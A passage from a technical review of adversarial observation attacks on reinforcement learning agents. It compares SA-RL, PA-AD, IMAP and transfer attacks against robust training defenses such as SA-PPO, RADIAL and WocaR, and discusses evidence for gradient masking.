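SA-RL has to find a value for every number in the observation. That is feasible for Hopper's 11 sensor readings but not for the 28,224 pixel values of a standard Atari observation. Sun and colleagues' PA-AD attack divides the work between two parts. A "director" learns through reinforcement learning which action to make the victim take next. An "actor", which doesn't learn, uses the victim's gradients to look for an observation that triggers this action.

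If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director names a target action â, and the actor solves

maximize π(â|ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|ŝ), over ŝ in B(s).

For a robot, the director outputs a target torque for each joint, and the actor minimizes the distance between π(ŝ) and that target. If the victim samples its actions from a distribution, the director instead outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that, in theory, this restriction doesn't weaken the strongest possible attack, because at least one such attack always lies on the outer boundary of the policies the attacker can induce.

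In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions, and the actor computes the pixel changes. The attack lowered the undefended DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to −21 with ε = 0.0002, a twentieth of one brightness step. With the same ε and number of training steps, SA-RL lowered the score only to 20.

SA-RL can fail on small problems too. In MountainCar, where the state is two numbers and the worst possible score is −200, SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's score to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45. In theory, the optimum for both attacks is the most damaging attacker possible, but that attacker is hard to find by trial and error in MountainCar because the game gives little feedback. PA-AD's guarantee is weaker in practice when the victim acts randomly, because the implementation solves the actor's problem only approximately.

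### Robust robots under SA-RL and PA-AD

The next table combines the results of Sun and colleagues with the scores Liang and colleagues reported for RADIAL and WocaR. ATLA here means the version with memory and the SA penalty. The budgets are the same as before.

| Robot | Defense | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
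| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Hopper | RADIAL | 3,740 | 2,141 | 1,722 | 1,439 |
| Hopper | WocaR | 3,616 | 3,277 | 2,390 | 2,579 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Walker2d | RADIAL | 5,251 | 3,572 | 3,320 | 1,395 |
| Walker2d | WocaR | 4,156 | 4,093 | 3,770 | 2,722 |
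| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| HalfCheetah | RADIAL | 4,724 | 3,864 | 3,253 | 2,674 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR | 6,032 | 5,319 | 5,365 | 4,269 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

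PA-AD caused the lowest return in 16 of the 18 rows, often by a wide margin. On Ant, it made SA-PPO run backward. On Walker2d, SA-PPO had seemed to keep about two thirds of its return, but PA-AD left it with less than a quarter. That is slightly more than the 804 the undefended agent kept under PA-AD, so the defense helped, but far less than the earlier scores suggested.

ATLA trains against SA-RL, and PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD. On all four robots, each scored higher than the other under the attack it trained against. ATLA's lead under SA-RL was at most 243 points, while PA-ATLA's lead under PA-AD was always more than 1,000. WocaR trains against neither attacker, and its worst score was the highest of the five defenses on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

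### Robust Atari agents under PA-AD

Sun and colleagues also attacked published Atari agents, giving every attack 30 PGD steps. Within SA-DQN's training budget of 1/255, PA-AD did not lower the agent's return on BankHeist, as expected from its many certified actions. On RoadRunner, where far fewer actions have a certificate, PA-AD cut the return from 46,440 to 38,652. Greedy Worst-Case Reward, the estimate based on output bounds, had not ruled out a return of 0 on RoadRunner, but PA-AD did not cause one.

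RADIAL-DQN also trains at 1/255, but its original paper reported good returns at higher budgets. At 3/255 on RoadRunner, PA-AD lowered its return from 39,102 to 1,366. The other attacks gave strange results:

| Attack on RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner, 3/255 | Return |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 23,766 |
| Push toward the action with the lowest Q-value | 39,866 |
| Make the preferred action less likely | 9,808 |
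| The same objective, with momentum in the search | 35,598 |
| PA-AD | 1,366 |

Random noise did serious damage, while 30 gradient steps toward the worst-rated action did none. That looks like gradient masking, but it may also be that no perturbation within the budget can trigger the worst-rated action, in which case the attack may leave the agent's choice unchanged. PA-AD's director learns from experience which targets work.

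The effect of momentum is harder to explain this way. Momentum, which keeps part of the previous step's direction, normally helps a search, but here attacks with the same objective did far less damage when they used it. This suggests that the result depends heavily on the path the search takes, as it would if the gradients were misleading.

Liang and colleagues give more evidence of this kind. In their tests at 3/255, MinBest and PGD are both meant to make the agent's preferred action less likely. MinBest takes one gradient step, and PGD takes ten.

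| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
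| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

Against the undefended agent, ten steps did more damage than one. Against all three defended agents on BankHeist, one step did more damage than ten, which is the first of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. (The paper prints the same PGD score and standard deviation for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, so one of them may be a copying error.)

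This still doesn't prove masking. PGD's steps may have been too small to use the whole budget, which MinBest always uses. Liang and colleagues also tried PGD with 50 steps and found no further drop, but those steps may have been too small as well. Neither attack controls which action replaces the preferred one, either, so the attack that searches better may still cause the less harmful action.

### IMAP: less access, more exploration

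SA-RL explores by adding random noise to the adversary's output, so it may never find a weakness that takes a long sequence of changes to expose. It also uses the victim's training reward, which an outsider would rarely know. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with an attack called IMAP.

An IMAP attacker sees the true state and whether the victim succeeds at its task, for example by running far enough. It doesn't see the training reward, which may include penalties for effort or contact forces. Nor does it have the victim's weights, activations or value function. To make up for this sparse feedback, IMAP adds an exploration bonus J_I to the adversary's objective:

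J = −(victim's expected success) + τ · J_I.

Zheng and colleagues define four bonuses:

- State coverage (SC) is the entropy of the states visited under the current adversary. It is highest when the visits spread evenly.
- Policy coverage (PC) is the entropy of the states visited under all adversaries so far, so it favors places that the whole training run has neglected.
- Risk (R) rewards the adversary for bringing the victim close to a chosen bad state. By default this is the starting position, since a robot that stays there has made no progress.
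- Divergence (D) rewards the adversary for acting differently from its own past versions. A separate network imitates those versions, and the bonus is the KL divergence from it.

SC and PC require an estimate of how often the adversary has visited a state. IMAP estimates this from the distance to the K-th nearest recorded state, which is large where visits are rare.

A bonus can steer the adversary's training away from its main objective. In an optional version of IMAP, the bonus has weight τ = 1/(1 + λ), with λ starting at 0. If an update weakens the attack, λ rises and the weight falls. At λ = 3, for example, the weight is a quarter of its starting value.

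Exploration matters most when feedback is rare. In a version of Walker2d that rewards the victim only for crossing a distant line, SA-RL lowered the victim's score from 0.95 to 0.85 in 5 million steps. IMAP with the risk bonus lowered it to −0.04 in half a million steps.

The table below gives average returns over 300 episodes on the four standard robots. ATLA-SA is ATLA with the SA penalty. The ATLA-SA and WocaR agents are of the same kind as those in the previous robot table. The SA-RL scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because Zheng and colleagues gave SA-RL the same limited feedback as IMAP.

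| Robot | Victim | No attack | SA-RL | IMAP-SC | IMAP-PC | IMAP-R | IMAP-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 2,559 | 875 | 689 | 639 | 672 | 808 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,826 | 1,282 | 1,346 | 1,714 | 2,278 |
| Hopper | ATLA-SA | 3,291 | 1,585 | 1,685 | 1,536 | 1,807 | 1,823 |
| Hopper | RADIAL | 3,740 | 1,622 | 2,194 | 1,647 | 1,871 | 1,895 |
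| Hopper | WocaR | 3,616 | 1,850 | 2,140 | 1,646 | 2,917 | 1,832 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,253 | 1,002 | 895 | 2,966 | 947 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,138 | 1,163 | 1,035 | 991 | 1,599 | 1,385 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,927 | 4,196 | 3,072 | 4,083 | 3,820 |
| Walker2d | ATLA-SA | 3,842 | 3,508 | 3,144 | 2,868 | 3,620 | 3,469 |
| Walker2d | RADIAL | 5,251 | 4,376 | 4,562 | 4,377 | 4,584 | 4,474 |
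| Walker2d | WocaR | 4,156 | 2,871 | 3,178 | 2,874 | 2,740 | 2,859 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 5,417 | 1,696 | 2,451 | 1,711 | 1,996 | 1,765 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 2,997 | 2,996 | 2,984 | 3,390 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA-SA | 6,157 | 4,170 | 4,311 | 4,202 | 4,395 | 4,231 |
| HalfCheetah | RADIAL | 4,724 | 1,654 | 1,669 | 1,641 | 1,791 | 2,563 |
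| HalfCheetah | WocaR | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 | 4,026 | 4,782 | 4,759 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 351 | 310 | 212 | 188 | 284 |
| Ant | ATLA | 4,894 | 0 | 428 | 70 | 696 | 0 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,698 | 2,720 | 2,643 | 2,722 | 2,746 |
| Ant | ATLA-SA | 5,359 | 3,125 | 3,228 | 3,156 | 2,611 | 3,125 |

The best IMAP variant reduced WocaR's return by 54% on Hopper, 34% on Walker2d and 38% on HalfCheetah. (The abstract refers to four tasks, but the paper's results include WocaR on only these three.) On Walker2d, the WocaR agent had learned to lower its body for stability, and IMAP made it lean forward until it fell.

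Most of this damage doesn't depend on the bonuses. SA-RL alone reduced WocaR's return by 49%, 31% and 29% on the same robots. The best of four IMAP variants beat SA-RL in 15 of the 22 rows, but this compares the best of four attacks with a single attack. Policy coverage, the best variant on average, beat SA-RL in 13 rows, sometimes by only a few points. No single bonus was best everywhere, so a tester should try several. On Ant, for example, only the risk bonus did much more damage to ATLA-SA than SA-RL did.

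### Planning ahead or masked gradients?

SA-RL uses no gradients, and it often does more damage than RS, which does. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the standard signs of gradient masking. But SA-RL differs from RS in two ways at once:

| | Chooses each step separately | Plans over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the victim's gradients | PGD, MAD, RS | PA-AD |
| Uses no gradients | Random noise, gradient-free search | SA-RL, IMAP |

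RS and SA-RL differ in both row and column, so SA-RL may do better just because it plans. The bridge example shows that a planning attack can beat a one-step attack even when the one-step attack optimizes its objective perfectly.

PA-AD and SA-RL both plan, but only PA-AD relies on the victim's gradients. If gradient masking protected the victim, PA-AD's actor would keep missing the director's targets, and PA-AD should do worse than SA-RL. Against SA-PPO, PA-AD did better on all four robots, by 3,807 points on Ant, so the gradients do lead to very harmful perturbations. Planning best explains SA-RL's advantage over RS on these agents.

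This is evidence against gradient masking only in the agents tested, which Zhang and colleagues trained with convex relaxation. It doesn't apply to the SGLD version of SA-PPO, which is more likely to mask its gradients. PA-AD's success also shows only that an attack can use gradients to find enough harmful perturbations to succeed, not that it can find all of them.

Of the agents in these results, PA-ATLA on Hopper gives the most reason to suspect gradient masking. Its reward was 3,002 under RS and 2,521 under PA-AD, which both use its gradients, but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Planning can't explain the gap between PA-AD and SA-RL. Masking could, because PA-ATLA trains against an attacker that relies on the agent's gradients, and the agent can defeat that attacker by making those gradients useless. But the agent may instead have learned to cope with the plans that PA-AD directors tend to find.

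The gap could also come from luck or tuning in the adversary's training. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL also beat PA-AD against an undefended agent (−660 versus −356), which had no defense to mask gradients. To find out, a tester could record the director's targets for PA-ATLA and have two actors pursue them from the same states, one using gradients and the other a gradient-free search. If the gradient-free actor triggers the target action more often, the gradients are masked. If both do equally well, the weakness lies in the targets PA-AD chooses.

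Comparisons across papers are less reliable. On Hopper, IMAP left WocaR with a score of 1,646 without access to gradients, while PA-AD left it with 2,579 in the tests of Liang and colleagues. The gap looks like masking again, but differences in the attacker's reward and tuning can account for much of it, since the two papers' SA-RL scores for WocaR also differ, by 540 points on Hopper and about 1,100 on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, IMAP left RADIAL with 4,377 and PA-AD left it with 1,395, so the gradients clearly helped there.

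This method of separating the two explanations mostly doesn't work for games with pixel inputs. SA-RL barely affects even undefended Atari agents, so its failure against a defended one is not evidence that the defense works. A black-box test of SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN needs another way to find harmful pixel changes.

### Opponents that adapt to the defense

In a two-player game, an attacker can influence what the victim sees without touching its sensors, by moving its own player in unusual ways. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) trained such opponents against fixed victims. As in SA-RL, a fixed victim becomes part of the opponent's environment. In a game where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, the opponent learned to collapse on the ground instead of blocking the runner. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack, the opponent won 60% of the games. With IMAP, the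 opponent learned to intercept the runner and won 84%.

Gleave and colleagues then continued training the victim against the adversary that had beaten it. The victim learned to withstand that adversary, but when they ran the attack again on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that beat it.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result for the board game Go in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They tested three defenses for programs that play better than any human, including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood new adversaries trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the same basic strategy as the old ones.

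## Perturbations transferred from another policy

A transfer attack takes its gradients from another network, the surrogate. It avoids the millions of steps with the victim that a learned adversary may need, and the weakness of SA-RL, which barely affects agents that take pixels as input. The surrogate's gradients may still lead to harmful perturbations if a defense has masked the victim's gradients.

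### The procedure

The attack itself takes three steps, and the last two steps below make its result interpretable:

1. Choose a surrogate, such as an agent trained separately on the same task or a network that imitates the victim.
2. At each step of an episode, search B(s) for the observation that most increases an objective on the surrogate, such as the change in its action.
3. Show that observation to the victim and record the return.
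4. Attack the same victim at the same budget with random noise, and with a white-box attack that has the same objective and the same search.
5. Repeat the test on an undefended agent. If the transferred perturbations do no harm there either, the surrogate is probably at fault.

The noise has to match the attack in the norm that defines the attack's budget. A one-step ℓ∞ attack on a single Atari frame changes each of 7,056 pixels by exactly ε, so its ℓ2 norm is 84ε. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε has about the same ℓ2 norm, but it changes a few pixels by almost 4ε, well outside the ℓ∞ budget. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by exactly ε matches the attack in both norms.

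### What a success or failure implies

Suppose the victim's objective L is nearly linear within an ℓ2 budget of ε, and let g be its gradient. A white-box step of length ε along g raises L by ε‖g‖. A step of the same length along the surrogate's gradient raises it by

ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For a random direction in n dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size and as often negative as positive. That is 0.006 for an Atari observation of 28,224 numbers, but 0.3 for Hopper's 11 sensor readings. A surrogate with cos θ = 0.1 would therefore be about 17 times as effective as noise on the Atari agent, and a tenth as effective as the white-box step. On Hopper, the same surrogate would have less effect than noise typically has.

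Since cos θ can't exceed 1, a transferred perturbation can't beat the white-box step as long as L is linear. If one does beat it, either the white-box search was poor or L curves so sharply within the budget that the gradient at s poorly predicts how L changes. If the white-box search still can't match the transferred perturbation after more steps and random restarts, the victim's gradients are masked.

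As in other tests for masking, the tester should compare values of L at recorded states, not returns.

| Result on the robust agent | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No more harm than noise | Nothing about the defense, unless the same procedure works on an undefended agent |
| More harm than noise, but less than the white-box attack with the same objective | The victim shares a weakness with the surrogate; no sign of masking |
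| More harm than some white-box attacks, but less than the strongest | An evaluation that used only the weaker attacks was misleading |
| A better objective value than a thorough white-box search finds | Gradient masking |

### Choosing a surrogate

Inkawhich and colleagues compared a separately trained agent with three surrogates that an eavesdropper could train without access to the environment:

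- An imitator predicts the victim's action from its observation.
- An assessor predicts the discounted reward that will follow an observation.
- A "psychic" predicts the next frame.

They attacked DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games. The imitators did about as much damage as the separately trained agent. The assessors generally needed a larger budget, and the psychics were weaker still except in Breakout, where nothing moves independently of the agent's play.

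Perturbations computed on a psychic still fooled the agents, even though a psychic outputs an image instead of choosing between actions. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a surrogate only needs to learn a related task that makes it rely on image features similar to those the victim uses. Its decision boundaries don't have to resemble the victim's.

A stronger attack on the surrogate doesn't always transfer better. In the same experiments, an iterative attack with momentum did no better than a single gradient step. The extra steps may have overfitted the perturbation to the surrogate, so a tester should try both attacks.

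For a robust victim, the surrogate's training also matters. Robust training removes many of the weaknesses of an undefended network, so perturbations computed from a vanilla surrogate's gradients may exploit weaknesses that the victim no longer has. An attack on a robust surrogate has to find weaknesses that survive robust training, which the victim is more likely to share.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested this on image classifiers, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images for which the attack changed the victim's prediction. GHOST creates many variants of one surrogate, and BASES combines several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each by querying the victim.

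| Attack | Surrogate | Undefended ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Vanilla | 49.4 | 0.5 |
| GHOST | Robust | 18.0 | 8.2 |
| BASES | Vanilla | 81.1 | 1.3 |
| BASES | Robust | 17.9 | 12.6 |

Robust surrogates raised the average success rate across all attacks by 6.4 percentage points against robust classifiers and lowered it by 35 points against the undefended classifier. Djilani and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the networks' gradients on 1,000 images. The robust classifiers' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

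Testing with only vanilla surrogates would have suggested that almost nothing transfers to Swin-L. Robust surrogates exposed more of its weaknesses, but even the best transfer result was less than half the 26% that AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, achieved on the same network. These results gave no sign of gradient masking.

No published study seems to have made this comparison for observation attacks on policies. The closest evidence comes from Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. They trained adversaries to disconnect power lines in a simulated grid run by a reinforcement learning agent, then used each adversary against other agents. Scores run from −100 to 100, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

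The NANYANG agent, which placed third in a grid-control competition, scored −51 against adversaries trained on it. It scored −65 against adversaries trained on the competition's winner and −7 against those trained on a weak baseline agent. Pan and colleagues conclude that training against a stronger agent produces a stronger adversary.

But their "stronger" agent was the one that ran the grid best without an attack, which doesn't make it robust. Cutting a line also changes the true state of the grid rather than the agent's observation. These adversaries learned by trial and error, so masked gradients can't explain why the transferred ones did better. The search against the NANYANG agent itself was probably just less successful.

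### When noise does as much damage

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, showed that a transfer test without a noise control can be very misleading. They recorded 500 episodes of each undefended agent and trained a network to predict its actions from past observations and actions. For DQN agents, the network predicted the next action with 97% accuracy in Pong, 86% in Space Invaders and 93% in CartPole. They then used this network to compute FGSM and PGD perturbations and added them to the agents' observations.

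No attack did significantly better than Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 length in any of the three games. In Pong, perturbations with a length of 0.8 were enough to make the agent fail, but noise of that length lowered the returns almost as much. Spread evenly over one frame, a length of 0.8 is about 2.4 brightness steps per pixel.

In CartPole, the transferred perturbations, computed from the surrogate's gradients, changed the agents' actions more often than noise did, but the extra changes hardly lowered the return. A tester may therefore find successful transfer when counting changed actions but none when measuring returns.

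Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small random noise badly hurt ordinary Atari agents, although the linear estimate suggests that noise should be a very weak attack on Atari frames. Undefended agents must therefore be fragile in a way the estimate doesn't capture. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the agents overfit, because game frames never contain noise, occlusion or changes in lighting. They therefore trained their victim agents with random noise before running any transfer attack, so the damage they report is much more likely to come from the surrogates' gradients.

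Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks also weakened as an episode went on. They think a successful attack pushes the agent into situations that the recordings don't contain, where the surrogate predicts the agent's behavior poorly. A surrogate of a robust agent may have the same problem if it is trained only on unattacked episodes. A tester could reduce this by recording the agent under attack and retraining the surrogate on those recordings.

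### An imitator of SA-PPO

Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted the imitator attack to robots and called it Snooping. For each victim, they collected observations and actions from 100 episodes and trained an imitator with the same network structure. They then ran MAD, the attack that maximizes the change in action, on the imitator and fed the perturbed observations to the victim. Snooping has the same objective as MAD but uses the imitator's gradients instead of the victim's.

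The table gives average returns over 50 episodes under the paper's usual ℓ∞ budgets. The critic attack follows the gradient of a value estimate, and RS uses a separately trained Q-function.

| Robot | Agent | No attack | Noise | Critic | MAD | Snooping | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 2,509 | 1,130 |
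| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,928 | 3,808 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 4,079 | 3,412 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,616 | 3,283 |

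The results on undefended agents show where the surrogates worked. Snooping did far more damage than noise on HalfCheetah and Ant, but no more on Hopper, and on Walker2d the difference is within chance. (The paper lists the same Snooping score and standard deviation for a second undefended Hopper agent, so one of the entries may be a copying error.) Snooping didn't clearly beat noise against SA-PPO on Hopper either, but because it did no better against the undefended agent, that result is little evidence about the defense.

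HalfCheetah gives the clearest evidence for SA-PPO. Snooping cut the undefended agent's return by 77% and SA-PPO's by less than 1%. MAD also had no effect on SA-PPO, so the SA-PPO agent's actions are probably stable on this robot. But the agent gives up half of its unattacked return for this stability, and RS still finds some harmful perturbations.

Snooping, the transfer attack, left SA-PPO with a return 726 to 1,280 points lower than the critic attack did on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. An evaluator who had run only the critic attack would have reported that SA-PPO lost no return on these three robots, and snooping would have shown that this evaluation was weak. But RS, which uses the victim's own gradients, left SA-PPO with a lower average return than snooping did on all four robots, although the difference on Walker2d could be due to chance. The transfer results therefore give no sign that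 gradient masking weakened RS, the strongest gradient attack.

The comparison with MAD is a more precise test because Snooping and MAD have the same objective. SA-PPO's average score was lower under Snooping than under MAD on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, though by only 8 points on HalfCheetah. Only the 583-point gap on Ant is clearly too large to be chance. Against the undefended Ant policy, MAD was the stronger attack by 1,909 points, so the order reversed when the victim was SA-PPO. Gradient masking would produce this pattern.

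There are two reasons to doubt that explanation. SA-PPO earned a higher return on Ant under MAD than without an attack, so MAD's perturbations may have caused large but harmless changes in action. Snooping also beat MAD by 680 points against a HalfCheetah agent with memory that had no defense to mask its gradients. Measuring how far each attack moved SA-PPO's action would settle the question.

Transfer did beat RS in some of the same paper's tests. Against ATLA agents without memory, Snooping lowered the return to 1,769 on Hopper and 2,571 on Walker2d, while RS left it at 2,329 and 3,367. MAD, which uses the victim's gradients, reached 1,679 and 2,596, about the same as Snooping. The victims' gradients were therefore usable, and the weak part of RS was probably its critic. Without the MAD results, an evaluator might well have concluded that ATLA masks gradients.

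### One perturbation for every frame

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, transferred perturbations from vanilla Atari agents to agents trained with SA-DDQN, another name for SA-DQN. The attack computes a perturbation only once. It takes a random state from an episode of the vanilla agent and finds a small change that makes this agent choose another action. It then keeps only the direction v of that change and adds the same vector to every observation of the victim:

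ŝ = s + κ · v/‖v‖₂,

where κ is the ℓ2 budget. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's current observation, let alone compute a gradient during the game.

Korkmaz measures the damage as impact, the share of the possible loss that the attack causes:

impact = (Score_max − Score_set) / (Score_max − Score_min).

Score_max is the agent's score without an attack, Score_set is its score under attack, and Score_min is its score if it always takes the worst available action. In Pong, Score_max and Score_min are normally 21 and −21, so an impact of 0.5 means a score of 0 and an impact of 1 means the agent loses every point.

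The table gives the impact on SA-DDQN agents, averaged over ten episodes. The Gaussian noise has the same ℓ2 length as the transferred perturbations.

| Victim's game | Gaussian noise | Direction from a vanilla agent in the same game | Direction from a vanilla agent in another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

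The noise control rules out general fragility. In Pong, noise lowers the agent's score by less than one point, while a perturbation direction from a vanilla agent makes it lose every point. For RoadRunner and Pong, the other game was CrazyClimber, which looks nothing like either.

Korkmaz interprets this as evidence that vanilla and robust agents learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that help an agent choose actions but change under tiny perturbations. The results show that both kinds of agent share some harmful directions. They don't support the paper's stronger claim that the agents share exactly the same ones, since SA-DDQN may have lost many other weaknesses of vanilla agents.

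#### Was the perturbation within the trained set?

SA-DQN trains against ℓ∞ changes of up to 1/255, but Korkmaz uses an ℓ2 budget, κ, and gives no number for it. The paper sets κ to a level at which Gaussian noise has no significant effect. Noise is such an inefficient attack on thousands of pixels that this rule could allow a very large adversarial perturbation.

SA-DQN trains against perturbations that change each pixel by at most 1/255, which limits their ℓ2 length to 0.66. If κ is above 0.66, every perturbation of length κ therefore lies outside that set. A perturbation with a smaller κ may also lie outside it, because the change may be concentrated on a few pixels. One of Korkmaz's two methods for finding directions explicitly favors such sparse changes.

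The version of SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation had a certificate for every action in its Pong test episodes, so an attack that makes such an agent lose every point almost certainly uses perturbations larger than 1/255. If Korkmaz's agent was the gradient-trained version, which has no certificates, the perturbation could have been inside the set, but nobody can tell without a value for κ.

#### Why the result doesn't show masking

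Korkmaz reports no white-box attack on the SA-DDQN agents. A direction computed on SA-DDQN itself might do at least as much damage as the transferred one. The impact figures are therefore evidence of shared weaknesses, but not of gradient masking.

An ordinary PGD attack wouldn't be a fair comparison either, because it computes a new perturbation for every frame. In the paper's JamesBond results for a vanilla agent, perturbations computed separately for each state had an impact of only 0.098, while a single direction computed on the same agent in one random state had an impact of 0.612. The single direction kept pushing the agent toward the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the separate perturbations caused different actions in different states.

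This agent had no defense, and both attacks used its own gradients. If the single direction had been computed on a surrogate, the same gap could easily have been mistaken for gradient masking. A fair white-box control for the SA-DDQN results would compute one direction on the SA-DDQN agent, scale it to κ and add it to every frame.

The impact can also depend heavily on the method used to find the direction. On vanilla BankHeist agents, a single direction from the method that favors sparse changes had an impact of 0.764, compared with 0.118 for one from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for the smallest successful change. Noise had an impact of 0.078, so a tester who tried only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have found little more effect than noise.

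### RADIAL and WocaR

Few, if any, published studies test RADIAL or WocaR agents under transferred observation perturbations. The original papers don't include such a test, and neither Korkmaz nor Zhang and colleagues tested these defenses with their transfer attacks. Results for SA-PPO and SA-DDQN can't substitute for such tests, because the methods use different training losses and may leave different weaknesses.

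A transfer test would be especially worthwhile for RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN, since some of their white-box results already hint at masked gradients.

A tester could attack RADIAL-DQN with perturbations computed on three other agents: a second RADIAL agent trained from a different random start, a vanilla agent, and an SA-DQN agent. The tester would compute the perturbations at recorded states and measure how much each one reduces the lead of RADIAL-DQN's preferred action. If any of them reduces it clearly more than a long white-box search with restarts does, RADIAL-DQN's gradients are masked. The test should include a budget of 1/255, because RADIAL does not train against larger perturbations.

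## Perturbations outside the set the agent was trained for

An agent's robustness claim covers only the perturbation set it was trained for, so a successful attack from outside that set doesn't refute the claim. Such an attack also can't show that masked gradients misled an evaluation within the set. But people who deploy an agent can't choose the perturbations it will meet, so several groups have tested how far the protection extends beyond the training set of perturbations.

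### Larger budgets

The simplest way to go outside the set is to keep the same norm and raise ε. Oikarinen and colleagues used ten-step PGD at up to ε = 5/255 to attack Atari agents trained at ε = 1/255. The table gives average returns over 20 episodes. A3C is an undefended agent.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109 | 535 | 115 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
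| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 3,025 | 350 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

A small increase in perturbation size can end the protection. In Pong, SA-DQN had a perfect score at 3/255 and lost almost every point at 5/255. The undefended A3C agent did the same, so SA-DQN's score at 3/255 is little evidence that its training helped at that size.

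PGD can miss much more damaging attacks. On RoadRunner, for example, PA-AD reduced RADIAL-DQN's return to 1,366 with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that returns sometimes rose with the budget and took this as a sign that PGD is weak, but the rises in their tables are small enough to be due to chance.

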